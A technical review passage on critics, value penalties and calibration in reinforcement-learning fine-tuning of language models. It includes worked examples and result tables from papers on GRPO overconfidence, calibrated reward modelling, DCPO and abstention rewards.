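This method has no critic, and its value penalty amounts to raising the probability of responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference model, the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the distribution of preferred answers in the data, the penalty resembles supervised fine-tuning on those answers. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the policy approaches $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and the effect of the comparisons vanishes.

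A small example shows how learning fades. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model writes each half the time, and people prefer the first in 80% of comparisons. Let $a = \alpha/N$ be the penalty's weight per comparison, with $N$ comparisons, $\beta = 1$ and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ equal to the reference model. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the first response a probability of

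$$p = \frac{0.8 + 0.5a}{1+a}.$$

| Weight per comparison, $a$ | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 77.3% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 52.7% |

A stronger value constraint reduces learning gradually, with no sudden threshold. A constraint weight of 1 removes half of the policy's change from the reference model, and a weight of 10 removes more than 90%. The effect also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 1 lowers the probability from almost 100% to 77%.

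For a fixed dataset, Goshvadi and colleagues prove a guarantee with $\alpha = \sqrt N$. With 10,000 comparisons, this gives a weight of 0.01 per comparison, which has almost no effect in the example. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, and its error bound grows exponentially with the size of the reward parameters, so $\sqrt N$ is not a practical setting for every language model.

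The researchers tested the pessimistic form by training three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They built preference pairs from the answer key by matching each correct answer with each wrong one. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after 1,000 iterations, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. The penalty therefore prevented a decline without stopping learning. The researchers chose the hyperparameters that did best on validation data, so the result doesn't show how strong the penalty would have to be to stop learning.

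One experiment compared two strengths of the optimistic form on Reddit summaries, with a language model as the judge. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the win rate over the starting model fluctuated more during training than with $\alpha = 0.01$, but the trained policy did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. Both runs used the opposite sign to a pessimistic constraint, so they don't show how strong a pessimistic constraint must be to stop the policy from learning.

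### Pessimistic predictions for single tokens

A critic can also be made pessimistic about each partial response, for example by training several value heads and using the lowest prediction. Suppose three heads predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 after a conventional opening and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 after an unusual one. The unusual opening has the higher average, 0.6, but the lower minimum, 0.4. With bootstrapping, using the minimum steers the policy away from the opening that is probably better. The minimum also underestimates values on average, by 0.85 standard deviations if the three heads are equally accurate and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero.

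Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, try to keep the robustness of such a critic without its bias against promising responses. Their method, Distributional Value Modeling-based Policy Optimization, predicts a distribution of possible returns, represented by 200 quantiles and averaged over three heads. Extra losses treat the two ends of the distribution differently. The term for their spread is

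$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}} - \mathrm{Var}'_{\text{low}}) + \max(0,\ \mathrm{Var}'_{\text{up}} - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{up}})\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the predicted variance within the lower or upper tail and $\mathrm{Var}'$ is the variance in the training target. The critic pays a penalty if its lower tail is too wide or its upper tail is too narrow. Another term penalises an average prediction below the target's average. The policy still gets one advantage per token, the mean over the quantiles, so the tails affect it only by changing what the critic learns.

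The researchers varied the "risk interval", which controls these tail constraints, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column averages three science and four mathematics tests.

| Setting | Science | Mathematics | AIME 2024 | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 34.6 |
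| PPO | 2.8 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 37.3 |
| Risk interval 0 | 3.9 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Risk interval 0.05 | 3.8 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Risk interval 0.1 | 3.8 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 39.6 |
| Risk interval 0.2 | 3.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 37.4 |

Accuracy peaked at a constraint strength of 0.1, but even at 0.2 the model did better than before training and about as well as with PPO, so the sweep didn't include a strength that stopped learning. The peak is uncertain because two short competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC23, account for 2.5 points of the 2.7-point rise in average accuracy between 0.05 and 0.1. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so its 10-point rise equals three problems.

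Rewards were assigned by automatically comparing each answer with the most common of five answers from the starting model. Some of these labels were wrong, and a wrong label gives the same wrong reward every time, much like an error in a frozen reward model. This makes the sweep more relevant to preference training than one with perfect labels. But the sweep measured only accuracy, so it can't be used to tell how ECE changes with the strength of the constraint.

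Zhu, Xi and colleagues argue that a worst-case critic makes the policy overly conservative, but their own comparison gives this mixed support. A version of PPO that used the lowest prediction did worse than ordinary PPO after training on science (36.2% against 37.3%) but better after training on mathematics (36.0% against 34.7%). Both of its scores were above the 34.6% from before training. On unfamiliar tasks, its policy often wrote long, incoherent answers, and in the dialogue experiment it didn't keep to the required format. A policy with these faults has changed a great deal, so excessive caution doesn't seem to be its main problem.

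Only the dialogue experiment used a learned reward model. The average score was 86.3% before reinforcement learning, 85.2% after PPO and 86.8% after *DVPO*'s method. The result is encouraging for noisy preference rewards, but the gain over the starting model is only half a point, and *DVPO* did not sweep the risk interval on this task.

Clearer examples of excessive conservatism come from research outside language models. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports that conservative values learned from old data can lie far below the true value and slow later learning, although conservatism can also stabilise the first stages. Suppose a good action is worth 0.8 but is estimated at 0.2. A worse action that earns 0.4 then looks like an improvement, and the agent switches to it. *Cal-QL* (2023) prevents this initial unlearning by keeping the conservative values above those of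 a reference policy. Both papers study agents that choose actions by their estimated value, so the problem is less relevant to a critic used only as a baseline than to a frozen value model that replaces the reward.

Values that are too high can also weaken the learning signal. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared a critic trained with squared error to estimates from 256 continuations per partial response. The critic overrated partial responses that were likely to fail. If the true chance of success is 0.05 and the critic predicts 0.25, a rare success gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +0.95. At $\lambda = 1$, however, this error only adds noise.

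### Telling suppression from a reward ceiling

Reward can stay flat because the value function keeps the policy from improving or because there is little left to gain. The second explanation may apply to *DVPO*'s dialogue experiment, since the model already scored above 90% on two of the three measures in every domain before reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence from the starting policy helps distinguish a suppressed policy from one that has reached a ceiling. A suppressed policy hardly moves, so its KL stays near zero from the beginning. A policy at a ceiling has usually moved first, with reward and KL rising together before the reward levelled off. KL can also rise without any improvement. When Lian added an entropy bonus to PPO on an arithmetic game with checked answers, KL and the share of clipped tokens rose, but accuracy was lower than without the bonus.

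In a shared network, the developer can also measure the policy's share of the gradient in the shared layers before clipping:

$$\text{policy share} = \frac{g_p}{\sqrt{g_p^2 + c_v^2\,g_v^2}}.$$

In the earlier example, the share is 10% at a weight of 0.1 and 1% at a weight of 1. With Adam, the policy's step shrinks to these same fractions when both losses spread evenly over the same parameters. A small share doesn't prove that the value loss is suppressing the policy's updates, because the policy gradient also shrinks when the policy reaches a ceiling. The developer should therefore record $g_p$ itself. If $g_p$ stays steady while the share falls, the value loss is growing and suppressing the policy's updates.

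| Likely cause of flat reward | KL from the starting policy | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss dominates a shared network | Stays near zero | The policy gradient is steady, but its share is small |
| Value clipping leaves the critic out of date | Often still rises | Average returns stay well above or below the predictions |
| A pessimistic penalty ties the policy to the reference model | Stays near zero | KL and reward rise when the developer lowers $\alpha$ |
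| An excessive KL penalty | Stays near zero | KL and reward rise when the developer lowers $\beta$ |
| Bias from strong bootstrapping | Often still rises | Reward improves at $\lambda = 1$ |
| Reward ceiling | Rises, then levels off | Responses to the same prompt score about the same |

The KL penalty belongs in the table because its effect can look the same as that of a heavy value loss. When Lian varied the penalty in GRPO, accuracy was highest at coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01, and clearly lower at 0.04. GRPO has no critic, so a value function cannot have caused that drop.

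A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum, so a developer can't tell from the score alone whether the policy has reached a ceiling. Sampling eight responses to each of several prompts gives a better indication. If the best response usually scores well above the average for its prompt, the policy could still raise its reward by writing such responses more often. People might not prefer these responses, though, because the reward model may be overrating them.

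The most direct test is to restart from a saved checkpoint with the same prompts and either cut the value-loss weight by a factor of ten or block the value gradient from the shared layers. The developer should also reset Adam's running averages, which would otherwise still reflect the large value gradients, and repeat the original setting with the same reset for comparison. If reward and KL rise only in the modified run, the value loss was keeping the policy from learning.

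## Does a critic make the trained model more accurate or better calibrated?

A critic can help the policy reach a given accuracy with fewer rollouts, but there is little evidence that it makes the trained model better calibrated. In a controlled comparison by Bereket and Leskovec, PPO with a critic produced forecasts about as well calibrated as two methods without one. Standard GRPO made the same model badly overconfident because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Calibration also depends heavily on the reward. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher even when they are wrong, which no baseline can correct.

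### Four methods on one forecasting task

The policy had to state the probability $\hat p$ that a yes-or-no outcome would occur. The reward was the log-likelihood of what happened, which is $\log\hat p$ if the outcome occurred and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, the average reward is −0.61 for a forecast of 0.7 and −0.76 for a forecast of 0.9. The forecast is checked against the real outcome, but that outcome is partly random, so even a perfect forecast of 0.7 scores poorly 30% of the time.

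Bereket and Leskovec began with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that stored, for each category, an adjustable probability of giving each of 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on results from a laboratory screen that used CRISPR to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes in cells. Each prompt named a gene and listed 15 marker genes describing a trait of the cell, and the model estimated the percentage chance that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect the trait. They tested the model on genes absent from training.

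The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | ECE: simulated | ECE: genes | Accuracy: simulated | Accuracy: genes | AUROC: simulated | AUROC: genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
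| GRPO, no division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

On the simulated questions, GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 in every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 in every category with a true probability below 0.5. This accounts for its ECE, because with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more likely outcome occurs 75% of the time on average, so a confidence of 0.99 is too high by 0.24.

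Accuracy does not show the problem because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 0.5. AUROC shows part of it, because the model no longer ranks a 95% case above a 60% case once GRPO has moved both to the same forecast.

The gene result probably overstates the harm a careful developer would see. For the other three methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its validation reward had started falling early, to see where it would end up. PPO's clipping seems harmless here. On the simulated questions, ten gradient steps per batch with a clipping limit as tight as 0.001 left the ECE of the other three methods at 0.008 or less.

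### How the division produces overconfidence

All the forecasts in a group concern the same question, so the same outcome determines all their rewards. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the outcome occurs, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities if it doesn't. For a true probability $p$ and a large group, Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected GRPO advantage of a forecast is approximately

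$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(\hat p)] \approx p\,\frac{\log\hat p-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{\log(1-\hat p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Without the two divisors, this is the true advantage. With them, each outcome has its own scale. Take a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, when the true probability is 0.7:

| Outcome | Frequency | Reward of 0.7 | Reward of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, after division |
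|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs | 70% | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Does not occur | 30% | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.9 gains a little when the outcome occurs and loses a lot when it doesn't. Under a proper scoring rule, the large loss makes overconfidence score worse on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks the loss to the same size as the gain. Because gains are more frequent, GRPO then reinforces the worse forecast.

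The same happens in larger groups once the forecasts have converged. Suppose they lie close to a value $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$. Near $m$, $\log\hat p$ changes at a rate of $1/m$ and $\log(1-\hat p)$ at a rate of $-1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_1 \approx s/m$ and $\sigma_0 \approx s/(1-m)$. Substituting these gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(\hat p)] \approx (2p-1)\,\frac{\hat p - m}{s}.$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, forecasts higher than the group's average have a positive expected advantage wherever that average is. The policy therefore keeps raising its forecasts until it reaches the highest one available, as it did on the simulated questions. Without division, the expected advantage is

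$$(\hat p-m)\left(\frac{p}{m}-\frac{1-p}{1-m}\right),$$

which vanishes at $m=p$, so the forecasts settle at the true probability.

The formula for GRPO no longer contains the logarithm, so other smooth scoring rules should lead to the same overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for a reward based on the Brier score and found the same pattern. They also found that the bias is negligible while forecasts are spread evenly over the range, because $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are then equal, and that it grows as the policy becomes more certain.

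Normalising advantages across a whole batch should not have this effect, because it divides every advantage by the same number. The harm arises when the divisor depends on the outcome of the individual question.

These results support only a limited conclusion about critics. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without division use different baselines, and their ECEs on the gene data lie within 0.004 of one another. Any valid baseline, whether a critic or the mean of the other responses, preserves the scoring rule's incentive to report the true probability. However, Bereket and Leskovec used the critic only with $\lambda = 1$. With bootstrapping ($\lambda < 1$), critic errors could bias the reasoning that leads up to a forecast. They should affect the forecast itself less, because it comes near the end of the response, where the actual reward still has most of the weight.

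These results apply directly to using reinforcement learning to train a judge model that predicts which of two responses a person will choose. Each comparison has one recorded choice, and every sampled prediction is compared with it, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards should make the judge overconfident. The results are less relevant to training a chatbot on reward-model scores, since those scores do not reward accurate probabilities.

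### Forecasting real events

The same problem with division occurs in real-world forecasting. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, along with news headlines from before each forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question once, in chronological order.

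With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident, since some market questions have nearly certain answers, but the GRPO model also gave a probability of 1 to events described as somewhat uncertain in its own reasoning. Without the division, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off into fragments, so the researchers added penalties for such text before training on a larger dataset.

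They also tried ReMax, which usually uses the reward of a greedy response as its baseline. They describe their baseline as a learned value estimate, though, which would make it a kind of critic. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, the ReMax model did best, with a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The next table shows results on 1,265 later market questions after the researchers added 100,000 automatically generated questions to the training data.

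| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The learned baseline in ReMax had no clear advantage over the group mean. ReMax's Brier score was better by 0.002 and its ECE was worse by 0.008, both well within the uncertainty. ReMax also used twice the learning rate and combined seven forecasts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

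The choice of scoring rule may matter more. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 7,100 questions drawn from news events. They varied only the reward, using five proper scoring rules. In theory, the same honest forecast is optimal under all five. Every version subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and none used a critic.

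| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Beta(2,8) rule puts most of its weight on errors at low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), the weight at a forecast of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the weight at 0.5, so correcting a forecast from 0.2 to 0.1 improves the score very little. Only 28.5% of the test events occurred, so many questions needed low forecasts. That probably explains why Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, although its Brier score still fell.

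ECE ranged from 0.043 to 0.095 across these rules, much wider than the 0.004 range across unbiased baselines on the gene data, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. The main comparison also had only one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three seeds, small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. The gap between Beta(8,8) and the other rules is large enough to take more seriously.

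### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference rewards can directly favour overconfidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of better and worse responses. To each response they added a line stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The table shows how often ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the first response the higher score.

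| First response | Second response | First scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Better, no confidence stated | Worse, no confidence stated | 92% |
| Better, high confidence | The same response, low confidence | 97% |
| Worse, high confidence | The same response, low confidence | 87% |
| Better, low confidence | Worse, high confidence | 41% |

A meaningless number at the end of the response was enough to reverse the reward model's choice in about half of all pairs.

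A better critic can't correct a reward model's bias toward confident wrong answers, just as it can't correct the overrated padding in an earlier example. Suppose the policy has just written a wrong answer and is equally likely to add "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 3", and the reward model gives the two versions 0.7 and 0.4. Whatever the critic predicts before the number, the 9 gets an advantage 0.3 higher than the 3. A more accurate critic only makes the updates less noisy, so the policy more reliably learns to claim high confidence.

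Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward, in two ways. PPO-M (PPO with calibrated reward modelling) fine-tunes the reward model $R$ on copies of the preference data with added confidence statements. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, each with high or low confidence, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,\text{high})-R(y_c,\text{low})\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,\text{low})-R(y_r,\text{high})\big)\big].$$

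This trains the reward model to score chosen responses higher when they express high confidence and rejected responses higher when they express low confidence. Before this step, another reward model scored the high-confidence version of a rejected response higher 94% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 38% of the time, and its accuracy on the original pairs went from 83% to 82%.

PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation) leaves the reward model alone. The program removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

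$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5).$$

If the running average is 0.5, a response that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 1.3 with full confidence, and one that scores 0.1 gets −0.3. With no confidence, both get 0.5.

PPO-C's formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in $s$, so it is not a proper scoring rule. If a response's expected score is above average, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence, even when the response is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Second, all prompts share the same $\Delta$. If the reward model's arbitrary level for a prompt is high, every response to that prompt scores above $\Delta$, and PPO-C rewards confidence in all of them.

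The researchers trained two models with preference rewards and tested them on six sets of questions with known answers. The table shows their published results, averaged over the six sets, for models prompted to reason before answering. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Llama3-8B: ECE | Llama3-8B: accuracy | Llama3-8B: AUROC | Mistral-7B: ECE | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: AUROC |
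|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.348 | 58.3% | 0.57 | 0.342 | 61.8% | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.298 | 64.4% | 0.58 | 0.337 | 63.4% | 0.56 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.348 | 63.9% | 0.54 | 0.333 | 63.8% | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 0.256 | 66.1% | 0.57 | 0.272 | 63.5% | 0.60 |
| PPO-C | 0.208 | 65.8% | 0.58 | 0.296 | 64.3% | 0.60 |

In these averages, ECE is lower after ordinary PPO than before training because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy went from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 both times, as they would if the model's confidence were near 100% on every answer. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.52, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones before or after training.

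PPO with confidence prompts tests the effect of the biased reward model more directly. A quarter of its single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the responses. Llama's ECE was 0.348 with this version, up from 0.298 with ordinary PPO, while Mistral's hardly changed.

Both corrections lowered ECE without reducing average accuracy. AUROC also improved with Mistral but not with Llama, so most of Llama's improvement in ECE came from stating lower confidence in general. Scores on two benchmarks of conversation and instruction-following stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

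Every reinforcement learning run here used PPO, so the results don't measure what the critic contributed. A variant for DPO, which has no critic, suggests that calibration can improve without one. Adding the confidence comparisons to DPO training lowered Mistral's average ECE from 0.329 to 0.184. Further DPO training on the same data without the comparisons lowered it only to 0.241.

### When better calibration costs accuracy

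A developer can also add calibration to a checked reward. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $R$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R-(R-q)^2.$$

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with GRPO and with the paper's own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), on an 8-billion-parameter model. All rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics answers or programs. The figures are accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

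| Test | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0 / 0.105 | 90.2 / 0.051 | 90.2 / 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 / 0.515 | 32.8 / 0.224 | 41.6 / 0.188 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3 / 0.593 | 24.1 / 0.134 | 28.3 / 0.130 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0 / 0.393 | 26.7 / 0.231 | 31.4 / 0.223 |

RLCR improved calibration on all four tests, but accuracy fell on the three hard ones. The reward formula may explain this drop. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and states its confidence as $q=p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. An ordinary correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases, so RLCR rewards improvement less on hard problems and more on easy ones. The 7-point drop on AIME 2024 is uncertain, though, because it amounts to about two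 of the test's 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the accuracy and calibration gradients. They prove that the two gradients point in opposing directions when confidence $\phi$ and correctness $R$ are positively correlated and average confidence $c$ exceeds accuracy $a$. Under these conditions, correct responses tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more probable also raises average confidence. Better calibration requires lowering it.

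The proof holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration error. But higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the calibration error is $(c-a)^2$ and accuracy may change, the inner product between the two gradients becomes

$$2(c-a)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big].$$

This is positive whenever confidence varies less than correctness does, and the two aims then agree, though they can conflict otherwise. In the GRPO run that Ma and colleagues describe, the variance of confidence was at most about 0.006, while the variance of correctness for a problem solved half the time is 0.25.

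DCPO avoids any conflict by giving the two parts of a response separate advantages. The reasoning and answer get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The confidence statement gets an advantage based on its distance from a target, which mixes the group's accuracy $\bar R$ with the response's own correctness:

$$r_{\text{conf}} = -\big|q - \big(w\bar R+(1-w)R\big)\big|.$$

With eight responses per prompt, the group's accuracy is a steadier target than whether a single response is correct. The ablation covered three values of $w$, with results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

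| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0$, own correctness only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| $w=0.5$, the main setting | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| $w=1$, group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| No separation of the two advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. This result is better evidence for DCPO than the gradient proof. Using group accuracy alone kept accuracy high but made confidence less reliable, presumably because every response to a prompt then had the same target, whether it was right or wrong.

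The theory behind DCPO does not fully cover its reward, either. The paper proves that the confidence converges to the true success rate under a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses absolute error, which is not one. Suppose 60% of responses are right and the policy can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. With $w=0.5$, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, so the best confidence to state is 0.8, although the true success rate is 0.6. With squared error, the best confidence would be 0.6.

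The group accuracy in DCPO estimates the prompt's value, which a critic also predicts. When there is only one response per prompt, a well-calibrated critic could in principle supply the target for the model's stated confidence, but Ma and colleagues did not try this. With preference rewards, a judge's binary verdict could replace correctness in the formula. The stated confidence would then estimate the chance of a favorable verdict, which differs from the chance of being correct wherever the judge is biased.

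### Rewarding a model for not answering

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value $c$ for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". The policy then maximises $p_S + c\,p_F$, where $p_S$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of success and fallback.

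This simple reward often failed. When RLOO trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with $c=0.4$, the model learned to abstain on every training problem. If the policy succeeds on only 10% of its attempts, abstaining earns 0.4 and attempting earns 0.1 on average, so abstaining is initially the better choice. But a policy that never attempts a problem can't get better at it, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as $p_F$ approaches 1. RLOO's updates are unbiased, so this failure comes from the objective, and using a critic as a baseline would leave the average update just as small.

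Arora and colleagues replaced the objective with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E).$$

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training still strongly pushes a policy that always abstains towards solving problems. One 4-billion-parameter model was trained with this objective under prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME problems, moving from the least to the most cautious prompt cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. If the least cautious prompt always produced an attempt, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from about 21% to about 67%.

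In Minesweeper, caution did not reduce the win rate. A separately trained model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0% when fallback earned nothing. With $c=0.5$, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that a safe fallback kept the policy in positions where it could still win.

All these rewards came from automatic checks, and the developer chose $c$. In preference training, the reward model sets the value of "I don't know" implicitly, and that value can vary from prompt to prompt. If the reward model scores a confident guess above "I don't know", the policy learns to guess, even if a critic predicts both scores accurately.

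## Can the critic's predictions be read as probabilities?

A critic's prediction can be read as a probability only if the reward is 0 or 1, and even then it is often far from the true chance of success. When the critic is only a baseline, at $\lambda = 1$, poor calibration makes updates noisier but leaves their average correct. When a developer uses the prediction as the reward, the policy learns to exploit the critic's errors. Nearly all the measurements come from math problems with checked answers, but experiments with frozen reward models show the same kind of exploitation in preference training.

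### What calibration means for each kind of reward

With a reward of 0 or 1, the value is the chance of success, so a critic is calibrated if the partial responses to which it assigns 0.7 go on to succeed 70% of the time. The same idea works on any scale. For a return $G$, a calibrated critic satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid \hat V(s)=v\big] = v \quad\text{for every prediction } v.$$

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) gives a related definition that replaces $G$ with the next reward plus the critic's next prediction. The paper divides a critic's error into calibration error and refinement error. A developer can remove the calibration error by remapping the predictions, for example by replacing every 0.95 with 0.5. The refinement error remains after any remapping because the predictions lack the information needed to correct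 it. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a critic that predicts 0.5 for both prompts is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

If a critic predicts reward-model scores, a calibrated prediction of 2.0 means that responses with that prediction score 2.0 on average. Neither 2.0 nor $\sigma(2.0)$ is a probability, because the Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities only for differences between scores. Subtracting a reference answer's score from the prediction gives an expected difference, but $\sigma$ of that difference can still differ from the average chance of beating the reference. Suppose half the responses to a prompt score 4 points above the reference and half score 1 point below it. The expected difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 82%, but the average chance of beating the reference is 63%. To predict the 63%, the critic would have to train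 on each finished response's win probability instead of its score.

The critic's predictions are also too high or too low on any prompt whose arbitrary score level it hasn't yet learned. Using a judge's binary verdict as the reward avoids this problem, but the critic then predicts that judge's approval, which may differ from other people's.

### How well calibrated are PPO critics?

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and treated the PPO critic's prediction at the last token as the probability that the answer was right. With a reward of 0 or 1, the critic's squared error is the Brier score, so ordinary critic training favours calibrated predictions. The table gives a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

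| Source of the probability | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction at the last token | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.665 |
| Confidence stated by a policy trained with a Brier reward | 0.177 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.459 |
| Confidence stated by an ordinary PPO policy | 0.560 | 0.223 | 0.301 | – |

The critic was well calibrated on the three mathematics tests but not on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions unlike its training problems. The policy answered only 3% of those questions correctly, so the critic's error of 0.665 means its predictions were far too high. A critic for preference training would probably need its calibration checked on each kind of prompt.

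The last token is also the easiest place to predict success, because the critic has the whole answer by then. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared predictions for partial responses with the success rates found by continuing each one repeatedly, again with checked rewards. Late in the response, the mean squared error was about 0.15 for an ordinary PPO critic, or a typical error of 0.39, and about 0.05 for a critic with additional information.

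Wu and colleagues found that the critic's predictions fell when the policy detected a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it. They attribute this delay to the critic predicting final success rather than the correctness of each step. But the true chance of success also falls at the mistake, unless the policy usually corrects such mistakes. The delay therefore suggests that the critic didn't detect the mistake either.

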